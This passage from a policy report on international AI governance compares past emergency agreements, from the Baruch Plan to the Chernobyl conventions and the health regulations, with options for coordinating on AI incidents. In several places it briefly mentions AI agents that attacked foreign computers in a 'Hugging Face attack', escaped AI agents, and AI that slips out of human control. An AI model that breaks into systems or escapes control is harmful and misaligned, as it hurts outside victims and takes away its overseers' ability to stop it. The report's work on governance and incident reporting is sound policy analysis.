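The next visible step came on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies to discuss carrying out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines they agreed on. By 31 December each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a process for introducing the controls. Minimum standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. Two months after the signing, the companies were still setting dates for their main promises. The dates let outsiders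 check whether each company has hired an auditor, but not what the auditor found.

The Accord would do little to help other countries in an emergency. A company that kept every promise might well prevent an accident like the Hugging Face attack, but if it didn't, the Accord would not require it to warn foreign governments or anyone else outside the company.

### China's position

China shares some of the American objections to outside control but wants an international institution. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which its foreign ministry published in October 2023, says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern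 AI.

Premier Li Qiang made a more specific proposal at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, calling for a World AI Cooperation Organization provisionally headquartered in the city. The action plan China released there backed the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which Kratsios later criticised. In July 2026, Xi repeated that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News.

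Washington and Beijing both want each country to set its own course, and both court developing countries that want their own AI systems. Kratsios offered those countries American technology, with government financing and volunteers to help install it, while Beijing offers them a seat in a new organisation. Neither government has offered foreign inspectors access to its laboratories.

China and the Trump administration differ most on the UN, which China wants at the centre of AI governance and the administration wants kept out of it. But China may support an institution without necessarily supporting an emergency mechanism. A body that spreads technology and coordinates standards could operate for years without requiring anyone to report an accident, and if it were based in Shanghai, American officials would probably suspect that China controlled it.

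### Rules written too early

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act supports the worry about premature rules. It dates from 1984, when few people had used a computer network. Read literally, it meant people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting non-work websites from an office computer, as Chesterman notes. The US Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021. Congress could have amended the law by itself at any time, whereas changing a treaty usually takes the consent of many governments.

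AI rules could become outdated even faster, especially fixed limits on training computation. National Law Review points out that a requirement to have effective controls and independent testing may last much longer than a rule about how to build a model. Similarly, an international duty to report that an AI agent has broken into a foreign computer would make sense whatever kind of model was involved. Expiry dates or a standing body with power to revise the rules would also help, but Kratsios and Trump distrust such bodies.

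Kratsios gives the example of nuclear power, which he says the world left unrealised for decades out of fear. But accidents caused much of that fear. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union. An industry that wants public trust therefore has some reason to care about safety in other countries.

Researchers can test this objection by checking how often early rules proved wrong and how long governments took to correct them, but they cannot learn from that record whether today's ideas about AI are mistaken.

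### Rivals who cheat

History also supports the fear that a rival will cheat. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge germ weapons programme. But the treaty had no inspections, so supporters of verification can cite the same case. The cheating also did not give the Soviet Union lasting dominance.

Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, WINS", which is hard to test. The United States built the first atomic bomb but lost its monopoly four years later. A lead in AI might last longer if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, but no earlier technology is similar enough to AI to settle the question.

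Every government can use this argument to justify cutting corners, which is why Guterres warned on 16 September of a "race to the bottom on AI safety". He accepted that national action was essential but called global coordination "indispensable". The risk that some parties will cheat is a serious objection to an agreed limit on development, but a poor objection to sharing warnings, because a company that reports an escaped AI agent can keep training its next model.

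### Speed and capture

National governments can move fast. In June the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models on national security grounds, and Anthropic then cut off all its customers, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026), an article on a conservative news site. Few international bodies could have acted so quickly. But the episode also gives users abroad a reason to want some coordination, since a foreign bank that relied on those models would have lost them because of a decision its own government had no part in.

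International bodies can act quickly, as the oil agency's response in March showed. Past emergencies provide a fairly direct test of the claim that such bodies are slow.

The evidence on regulatory capture complicates the arguments of both sides. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that he called such rules an anti-competitive "moat". Large companies can afford inspections that would ruin small ones, so the warning applies to any demanding treaty.

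But companies also influence national rules. In May a draft executive order would have given the US government 90 days to review powerful models before their release. Trump put off signing it after investors and others in the industry objected, and the order he signed in June allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In August the White House met the largest developers to discuss the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. Keeping regulation national does not prevent capture by industry, and foreign governments cannot rely on rules they are not allowed to read.

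### What existing law covers

Existing law already covers many uses of AI. Chesterman argues that AI mostly speeds up and changes activities that already fall under some country's jurisdiction, and that product liability and human rights law can deal with many complaints about safety and bias. Some laws need only small changes, such as traffic rules that make it a crime to leave a car unattended. Kratsios proposed a similar approach. American states are also adding rules, including safety audits in Illinois and a process for validating AI auditors in California, according to Crowell & Moring.

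Trump's claim that his government already has the power it needs is less certain. The FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. On 4 October he also announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Baker Botts, its tasks include determining whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible, so his own officials are still studying what existing law allows.

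It is unclear whether existing law would adequately cover an accident like the Hugging Face attack. Hacking laws generally punish people who acted knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI apparently did not intend its agents to attack anyone. A victim could sue for negligence, but one in another country might have to do so in an American court, long after the damage. International law would not easily provide a remedy, because it holds states responsible mainly for their own acts and only in limited circumstances for those of private companies.

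A larger gap, according to Chesterman, is that there is no agreed red line against AI that people can no longer control or contain. Courts can award damages after an accident, but they can do little if nobody can stop the system that caused it.

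## How fast governments have agreed in past emergencies

International coordination is sometimes slow, but it can happen within days. The United Nations spent most of 1946 on plans to control atomic energy and agreed on none of them. In 2008, however, the US Federal Reserve arranged to lend dollars to the central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada within three days of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

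How quickly governments seem to have agreed depends on which start and end dates are used. Most emergencies have several possible start dates. Leaders can meet within weeks, but they usually need longer to agree on a text, and a treaty may take years more to become binding.

### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, and at first governments responded quickly. On 15 November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a UN commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union backed the proposal at a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December. The General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima.

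Some of the preparation began before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Moscow about the bomb project and start negotiating, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). In March 1946 advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished a detailed plan known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They believed that inspections alone could not control atomic weapons, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no government would be left with all of them if the system broke down.

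Bernard Baruch turned this into the official American proposal and presented it on 14 June. President Truman had chosen Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch left more of the mining to private companies and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. In his speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he made an early version of the argument for deciding in advance. He warned that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months.

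The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a draft treaty banning atomic weapons. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time, governments would have three months to destroy their stocks and six months to pass laws punishing violations. The Security Council would oversee the system, and its permanent members would keep their veto.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working, while Gromyko's plan required it to destroy them first. No other country had any bombs, so only the United States would have had to disarm. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). The vote did not settle the matter, because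 the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan no longer had any prospect of adoption, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*.

Historians have several explanations for the Baruch Plan's failure. One is the order of its steps. Baruch wanted an early survey of uranium, which would have shown the Americans what the Soviet Union had before the United States gave up anything important. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards while the United States decided whether to keep playing. Another explanation is that any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed secrets the Soviet Union thought vital to its security.

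A simpler explanation is that neither side wanted an agreement enough. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. However, the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows from documents in Stalin's files that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. A month earlier, a scientific adviser to his government had warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any checks, so Stalin may only have wanted a better argument. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

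Baruch was a stubborn negotiator. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that he made his first concession only after months of talks, when most of the commission opposed his demand for an immediate vote. He also fought hard over the veto, but it probably mattered little. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others would have had to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan.

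### The Moscow-Washington hotline

President Kennedy told the public on 22 October 1962 that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, he and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to exchange letters through embassies and telegraph offices. A messenger brought Khrushchev's letter of 26 October to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the embassy's telegram with the translation is marked 7 p.m., according to the JFK Library's *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). Maranzani (2013), in *In Case of Emergency*, puts the full delay for one message at more than 12 hours. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, says a letter could take up to 24 hours to translate, encode, decode and deliver.

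On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed direct communication links between capitals at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The American and Soviet delegates signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 that took effect the same day. The hotline was ready on 30 August, according to the History Channel's *Hotline established between Washington and Moscow*. It carried typed messages, not speech, over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier.

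Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* includes a State Department history that traces the concern behind the hotline to 1954, when the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack. In April 1962, six months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between leaders in a draft treaty on general disarmament. The Soviet Union added something similar to its own draft in July. Both governments had therefore accepted the principle, but each had put it in a broad disarmament treaty that the other would not sign. After the crisis, the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures separately. Separating the hotline from the disarmament treaties may have sped up agreement as much as the fear caused by the crisis did.

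The negotiators also avoided deciding what kind of incident should justify a message, a question that now faces the United States and China. The United States said in its paper that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list every situation in advance. It suggested only that the line be for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. Even without a list, the United States was able to use the line during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when it wanted to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet in the Mediterranean. The precedent suggests that Washington and Beijing could open their AI channel before they agree on which incidents justify a message, though each would still need a domestic rule requiring companies to report incidents.

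Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step" and hoped for broader agreements. The talks that produced the next agreement began 25 days later.

### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

Negotiators from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled a treaty on 25 July. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

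The ten days in Moscow came after almost five years of work. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear explosions, and the three governments began negotiating there on 31 October. They paused testing during the talks until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

The main obstacle was underground testing. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

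The way around this had been available since August 1962, when the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties, one banning all tests and one exempting underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both, but in July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban that exempted underground tests. Each side could detect the other kinds of test from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The negotiators in Moscow could spend their time on smaller matters, such as how a state could withdraw and how East Germany, which the United States did not recognise, could join.

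The Cuban crisis probably helped, because it gave both leaders a reason to show that they could work together. But public alarm about fallout had begun much earlier, after an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954 contaminated islanders in the Pacific and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The treaty came more than nine years after that test.

### The Chernobyl conventions

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant had picked up the fallout. The delay was an obvious problem for governments to solve, because neighbouring countries had lost two days in which they could have warned people and checked food.

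The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a special session on 21 May and asked government experts to draft two conventions. The experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, and a special conference of the agency's members adopted both texts on 26 September, exactly five months after the accident.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to tell others "forthwith" if an accident on its territory may send dangerous radioactive material across a border. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets out how a state can ask for help and on what terms others can give it. Each convention needed only three states to consent before it took effect, and a state could consent by signing alone. The notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention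 on 26 February 1987.

The experts needed less than four weeks because they could build on existing guidelines. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which released little radiation, governments settled for non-binding guidelines. The IAEA published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents and exchanging information in 1985. After Chernobyl, governments turned much of this material into law. The IAEA gave them an existing place to negotiate, an advantage that Chatham House also credits in its account of past crises.

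### The financial crisis of 2008

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and banks around the world stopped trusting one another. Many foreign banks had borrowed in dollars, which their own central banks could not print. On 18 September the Federal Reserve therefore expanded its swap lines, through which it lends dollars to another central bank in exchange for that bank's currency. By the end of October, 14 central banks had such lines.

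On 8 October 2008 the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland announced interest rate cuts together, most of them by half a percentage point. China cut its rates the same day without joining the announcement.

None of this needed a treaty or a vote in parliament, because each central bank already had the legal power to act. The Federal Reserve had opened its first swap lines of the crisis in December 2007, with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank, so in September it was enlarging a tool it had already used. But the Federal Reserve decided whom to help, and it turned down a request from Iceland, whose banks collapsed in October.

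Political leaders took longer. Finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 had met regularly since 1999, but the group's heads of government met for the first time in Washington on 14 and 15 November 2008. They adopted a declaration with a 47-point action plan. At their second summit, in London on 2 April 2009, they enlarged and strengthened the Financial Stability Forum, founded ten years earlier, and turned it into the Financial Stability Board. The Board coordinates the work of national financial regulators.

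New rules for banks came much later. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published the Basel III standards in December 2010. These require banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses, and to hold more assets they can sell quickly. The phase-in was due to start in January 2013, but the United States and the European Union began about a year late.

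Counting from Lehman's collapse also makes the response look faster. Credit markets first seized up in August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds, and the leaders' summit came 15 months later.

### The table of speeds

The table gives the days from each shock. In the first column, the count ends at the American proposal of 12 December 1962 for the hotline, and at the November 1945 meeting of the three Western leaders for atomic control. The last column assumes that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four months (about 122 days), as the UK AI Security Institute found.

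| Agreement and shock | Days to first meeting or proposal | Days to agreed text | Days to taking effect | AI doublings in the longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control (Hiroshima, 6 August 1945) | 101 | None; vote after 511 | Never | 4.2, to the vote |
| Hotline (Cuba, 22 October 1962) | 51 | 241 | 241 | 2.0 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (Cuba, 22 October 1962) | 266 | 276 | 353 | 2.9 |
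| Notification convention (Chernobyl, 26 April 1986) | 25 | 153 | 184 | 1.5 |
| Assistance convention (Chernobyl, 26 April 1986) | 25 | 153 | 306 | 2.5 |
| Joint rate cut (Lehman, 15 September 2008) | Not public | 23 | 23 | 0.2 |
| G20 leaders' declaration (Lehman, 15 September 2008) | 60 | 61 | No legal effect | 0.5 |
| Financial Stability Board (Lehman, 15 September 2008) | 60 | 199 | 199 | 1.6 |
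| Basel III (Lehman, 15 September 2008) | 60 | 822 | 1,569 | 12.9 |

The fastest treaty in the table, the notification convention, took about six months to become binding. At the current rate, AI systems could by then complete tasks almost three times as long as on the day of the accident. If a treaty took as long as the test ban to take effect, the tasks would be more than seven times as long. The Basel III timetable would allow almost 13 doublings, making the tasks several thousand times as long. This is not a forecast, because the trend may well slow long before then. If the doubling time rose to eight months, every figure in the last column would halve.

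Nuclear stockpiles also grew quickly in their early years. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. That is at least nine doublings in 12 years, or one every 16 months. The comparison is rough because the number of bombs and the length of a task are different kinds of measure, but it suggests that diplomats have dealt with fast growth before, though not as fast as the growth in task length.

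A count of doublings is also a poor guide to whether an agreement will still be useful when it arrives. The hotline worked whatever missiles the two sides built. The test ban prohibited tests in certain places, whatever the bomb design, so it has outlasted several generations of weapons. A duty to report a radioactive cloud applies to any reactor. These agreements stayed useful because their terms refer to an effect or a place. An AI treaty that relied on a fixed limit on training computation would become outdated much faster.

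### The years behind the last step

In each success, the quick stage came at the end of a longer process. The ten days of negotiations in Moscow followed 57 months of talks on a test ban. The experts in Vienna spent 26 days on conventions, but the IAEA had been studying the subject since soon after 1979. The G20 leaders met within two months because their finance ministers had been meeting for nine years and their officials already knew one another.

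Preparation is more useful when other governments have had time to study the proposals. The Soviet Union had about ten months to study the British and American draft of a limited test ban before it agreed to negotiate on that basis, and IAEA members had had the guidelines for over a year before Chernobyl. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was more detailed than any of these, but Americans had written it for their own government in about two months. It gave Washington a position but no information about what Moscow could accept.

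This matters for the "off-the-shelf" treaties that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. A draft that American and Chinese officials have already argued over would probably save time after an AI disaster, even if they had rejected it. A draft by one research institute, however careful, may be more like the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, though it could still help by giving officials something to argue about now.

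If years of preparation make the last step fast, governments that start from little in 2026 should not expect to match the speeds in the table. Before Chernobyl, the IAEA had almost 30 years of experience, a permanent staff and well over 100 member states, while the US-China channel was less than three months old in early December 2026.

### What the fast agreements left out

Governments agreed quickly in part by dropping the hardest subjects. The Chernobyl conventions contain no safety standards for reactors, although a badly designed reactor had caused the disaster. The IAEA's members did not adopt a Convention on Nuclear Safety until June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the accident. That convention relied on governments reviewing one another's reports and imposed no penalties.

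The conventions also do not cover who should pay for damage abroad. Some British farms faced restrictions on selling sheep until 2012, and their own government, rather than Moscow, compensated the farmers. In 1988 governments linked two older treaties on nuclear liability, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither.

Even the duty to notify has gaps. The convention sets no radiation level at which a state must send a warning, so the state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it could matter to other states. It also doesn't require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may do so voluntarily. A government that wanted to hide an accident could use either gap. Still, the convention gave other countries a legal right to a warning, which they did not have in April 1986. No government has such a right today for an escaped AI agent.

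The test ban left out underground explosions, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not join and continued testing in the atmosphere for years. The three original parties largely solved the fallout problem but did little to slow the arms race. Governments adopted a ban on all tests in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

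In finance, the strongest measures took the longest. The Financial Stability Board took less than seven months to create, but it cannot compel governments to act. Basel III took years, and became enforceable only as each country wrote it into its own rules. Under a later reform that works almost automatically, regulators score the largest banks on the danger they pose to the whole system, and any bank that scores above a set level must hold extra capital and accept closer supervision.

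The quick agreements can still be worthwhile despite these omissions, because a weak convention in force after six months may protect more people than a strong one that takes ten years. But a government that cites Chernobyl as proof that the world can act quickly on AI should say whether it means the duty to report an accident or the rules that might prevent one.

### What the fast cases have in common

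People who study these successes tend to point to four features: few decisive parties, a narrow subject, a ready draft and shared harm. The Baruch Plan failed, so any feature that was also present in 1946 cannot be enough for success on its own.

Only 12 governments sat on the UN Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and only two of them, the United States and the Soviet Union, were decisive. Far more governments took part in the Chernobyl conventions, which were agreed faster than the test ban was after the Cuban missile crisis. Having few parties therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, and it isn't necessary for a fast one, at least when the text requires little of its signatories. Supporters of a small-group agreement on AI can cite the hotline and the test ban, but they should also explain why the same two superpowers failed to agree in 1946.

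The Baruch Plan also had a ready draft, though only from one side, but it lacked the other two features. It covered everything from uranium mines to scientific research, and would have taken away the most powerful weapon that governments had or hoped to build. The harm was not shared either. The bombs had fallen on Japan, the United States felt secure in its lead, and Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb much. By contrast, American and Soviet leaders both believed in 1962 that they might die in a nuclear war, and in 2008 banks were failing on both sides of the Atlantic.

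A narrow subject has the best record of the four for fast agreement. The hotline, the test ban, the Chernobyl conventions and the joint rate cut all had narrow subjects, while the Baruch Plan and the much slower Basel III covered a great deal. The G20 leaders' declaration is an exception, since its broad 47-point plan took only two months, but it was not binding. A narrow subject is also partly a result of negotiation. Diplomats narrowed the test ban when they could not settle the rest, so advice to keep the subject narrow may amount to little more than advice to agree on whatever is possible.

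The fast agreements also did not require any leading power to give up an advantage or admit foreign inspectors to secret sites. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their bombs after the hotline and the test ban, and the Soviet Union kept its reactors after Chernobyl. An exchange of warnings about AI incidents would fit this pattern, but a treaty that stopped the leading companies from training larger models and put inspectors in their data centres would be much more like the Baruch Plan.

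These cases are a biased sample. Historians write about the Chernobyl conventions, the G20 summit and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer because they produced agreements or action. Nobody has a full list of the shocks after which governments met and achieved nothing. The State Department's history of the hotline mentions one failed attempt, a 1958 conference on surprise attack that ended without conclusive results. Three Mile Island led only to guidelines, and after COVID-19 governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. Including cases like these would make the typical response look slower and weaker than the table suggests.

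The Baruch Plan is also limited as a check. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it is a single case, which one large shock could have changed. It also differed from the later successes in so many ways that nobody can be sure which difference decided the outcome. The Cold War was beginning, only one side had the weapon, and there was no record of successful arms control to build on.

A study in Hatz's review attributes the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons mainly to the balance of power. It argues that the treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other, which gave both an interest in keeping the weapons from everyone else. If that is right, a better draft or a faster procedure would not have helped much in 1946. By the same argument, a strict AI treaty would be unlikely until Washington and Beijing both think they have more to lose from the race than from stopping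 it.

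## What should set the mechanism in motion

A coordination mechanism can have an excellent procedure and still fail because nobody starts it. Its designers can choose among three main kinds of trigger. The first is an event trigger, which is a described occurrence such as a radioactive release that may cross a border. The second is a measured threshold, such as the 7 per cent loss of oil supplies that starts the International Energy Agency's procedure. The third is the decision of one person, who can call a meeting whenever he or she thinks it necessary.

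Different parties can block each kind of trigger. The state where an event happens can deny that it happened or that it fits the description. Whoever holds the data can stall a measured threshold by withholding or disputing the figures. An official with authority to start the mechanism can do so without complete data or the state's agreement, but governments choose and fund that official, and they can refuse to act once they meet. For example, Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any threat to peace before the Security Council. Guterres used it over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023. The Council met two days later, and the United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution.

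### The International Health Regulations

The most developed alarm system is the International Health Regulations (2005), which bind nearly every country. They combine an event trigger with one official's judgement. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted them after SARS, a severe respiratory disease, spread from China to more than two dozen countries in 2002 and 2003. The previous version required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so it did not oblige China to report SARS.

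The new version describes what a dangerous event looks like. A government must ask whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, but this limit does not cover the time a local official takes to send it to them.

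WHO can follow up unofficial reports, such as newspaper stories, without waiting for a government to notify it. When WHO asks a government to verify a report, the government must reply within 24 hours.

WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the procedure, with recent changes marked. The Director-General first consults the government of the affected country. If they agree that there is an emergency, he can declare one and then ask an Emergency Committee of outside experts what countries should do. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, he takes the committee's advice before deciding. The government can nominate an expert to the committee and present its case, but cannot postpone the meeting to prepare.

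Neither the state nor the committee has a veto. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

The regulations are much weaker after the declaration. The Director-General issues recommendations on matters such as screening and travel, which lapse after three months unless he renews them. The regulations define these recommendations as "non-binding advice", according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A government that hides an outbreak or ignores the advice faces no penalty, while one that reports an outbreak can suffer for it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa.

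### January 2020

COVID-19 tested each part of this alarm in the space of a month.

- 31 December 2019: WHO staff in China found a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia with an unknown cause.
- 1 January 2020: WHO asked China for information. Wuhan closed the seafood market where several patients had worked.
- 3 January: China replied with details of 44 patients. The regulations had given it 24 hours.
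- 5 January: WHO informed all governments and published a notice. It advised against travel or trade restrictions.
- 9 January: Chinese authorities identified a new coronavirus as the cause.
- 11 January: Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, which let laboratories elsewhere start work on tests and vaccines.
- 13 January: Thailand confirmed the first case outside China.
- 20 January: A leading Chinese doctor, Zhong Nanshan, said on television that the virus was spreading between people.
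- 22 January: The Emergency Committee met and split roughly in half. Tedros asked its members to meet again the next day.
- 23 January: The committee was still divided, and Tedros did not declare an emergency. China locked down Wuhan the same day.
- 30 January: The committee met again and agreed that there was an emergency, and Tedros declared one.

On 23 January there were fewer than 600 confirmed cases, nearly all of them in China. A week later there were about 7,800, and the virus had reached 18 other countries. Committee members who wanted to wait pointed to the small number of cases abroad. Several also disliked that the regulations offered no level between a full emergency and nothing.

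The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Tedros set up at the request of WHO's members, reported in May 2021. Its chairs were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January 2020, so the declaration came about a week late. It was more critical of what governments did next, and called February a "lost month" because most countries waited to see what would happen. Many acted only in March, when WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force in the regulations at the time.

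Most governments did not use the time that the actual declaration gave them, so an earlier one might have changed little. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information without the affected government's permission, send investigators at short notice and declare an emergency as a precaution.

### What governments changed

WHO's members adopted amendments to the regulations on 1 June 2024. Under an opt-out rule, a change binds every state that does not reject it by a deadline. WHO spent the summer checking that the text matched in six languages and sent it to governments on 19 September. Governments had ten months to object, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, less than 16 months after their adoption. Four states had an extra year because they had rejected an earlier change that shortened these periods.

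The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). The South Centre (2025) reported that a few other countries also opted out, mainly to protect their sovereignty over health security. The rule lets most states act together without waiting for ratifications, but it cannot bind a government that opts out.

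The amendments include only part of what the panel wanted. If a government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other countries; the earlier wording was "may". WHO still has no right to inspect. A new committee will help governments carry out the regulations, but only in a "non-punitive" way.

Governments also created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a disease that needs a coordinated response and is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. Negotiators had also discussed an "early action alert" below the existing emergency, but they dropped it. Such an alert would have suited the divided committee of January 2020.

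The clearest improvement in speed came when one official used powers he already had. On 17 May 2026, WHO Director-General Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda after consulting both governments. According to WHO (2026), no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening the emergency committee. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) shows that laboratories had confirmed only ten cases by then, eight in Congo's Ituri province and two in Uganda. The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

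The alarm came much more slowly in an earlier Ebola outbreak in the same region. Congo announced that outbreak in August 2018. In June 2019, after deaths in Uganda, the WHO's emergency committee met for the third time and still decided that the outbreak was not an international emergency, according to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one in July.

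But the fast alarm of 2026 did not stop the disease. WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November. The virus had circulated for some time before anyone detected it, and there was fighting in Ituri. An early alarm gives responders more time, but when this one was declared, no vaccine or treatment had been approved for this species of the virus.

### The pandemic treaty

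WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It is an ordinary treaty that needs 60 ratifications, and the health policy scholar Suerie Moon described it as in "continued limbo" in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Contrary to that headline, governments cannot sign the treaty until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. They postponed the annex to get the main text through.

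Wealthy countries want scientists everywhere to have quick and easy access to samples and genetic data. Poorer countries, which waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines, want a guarantee that any country that shares a virus will receive the resulting drugs and vaccines. Under the main text, manufacturers that join the system would aim to offer WHO 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. If declaring an emergency obliges companies to hand over vaccines, they and their governments have a reason to argue that the threshold has not been met.

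In May 2026 WHO's members gave themselves another year to finish the annex. The African Group and the European Union then proposed rival systems, which differ on where to keep data and when the duty to share benefits should begin, according to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that negotiators ended their September round without consensus on which pathogens the annex should cover. A draft refers to any that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency, but governments still have to decide whether to add a list of examples and whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own sharing system.

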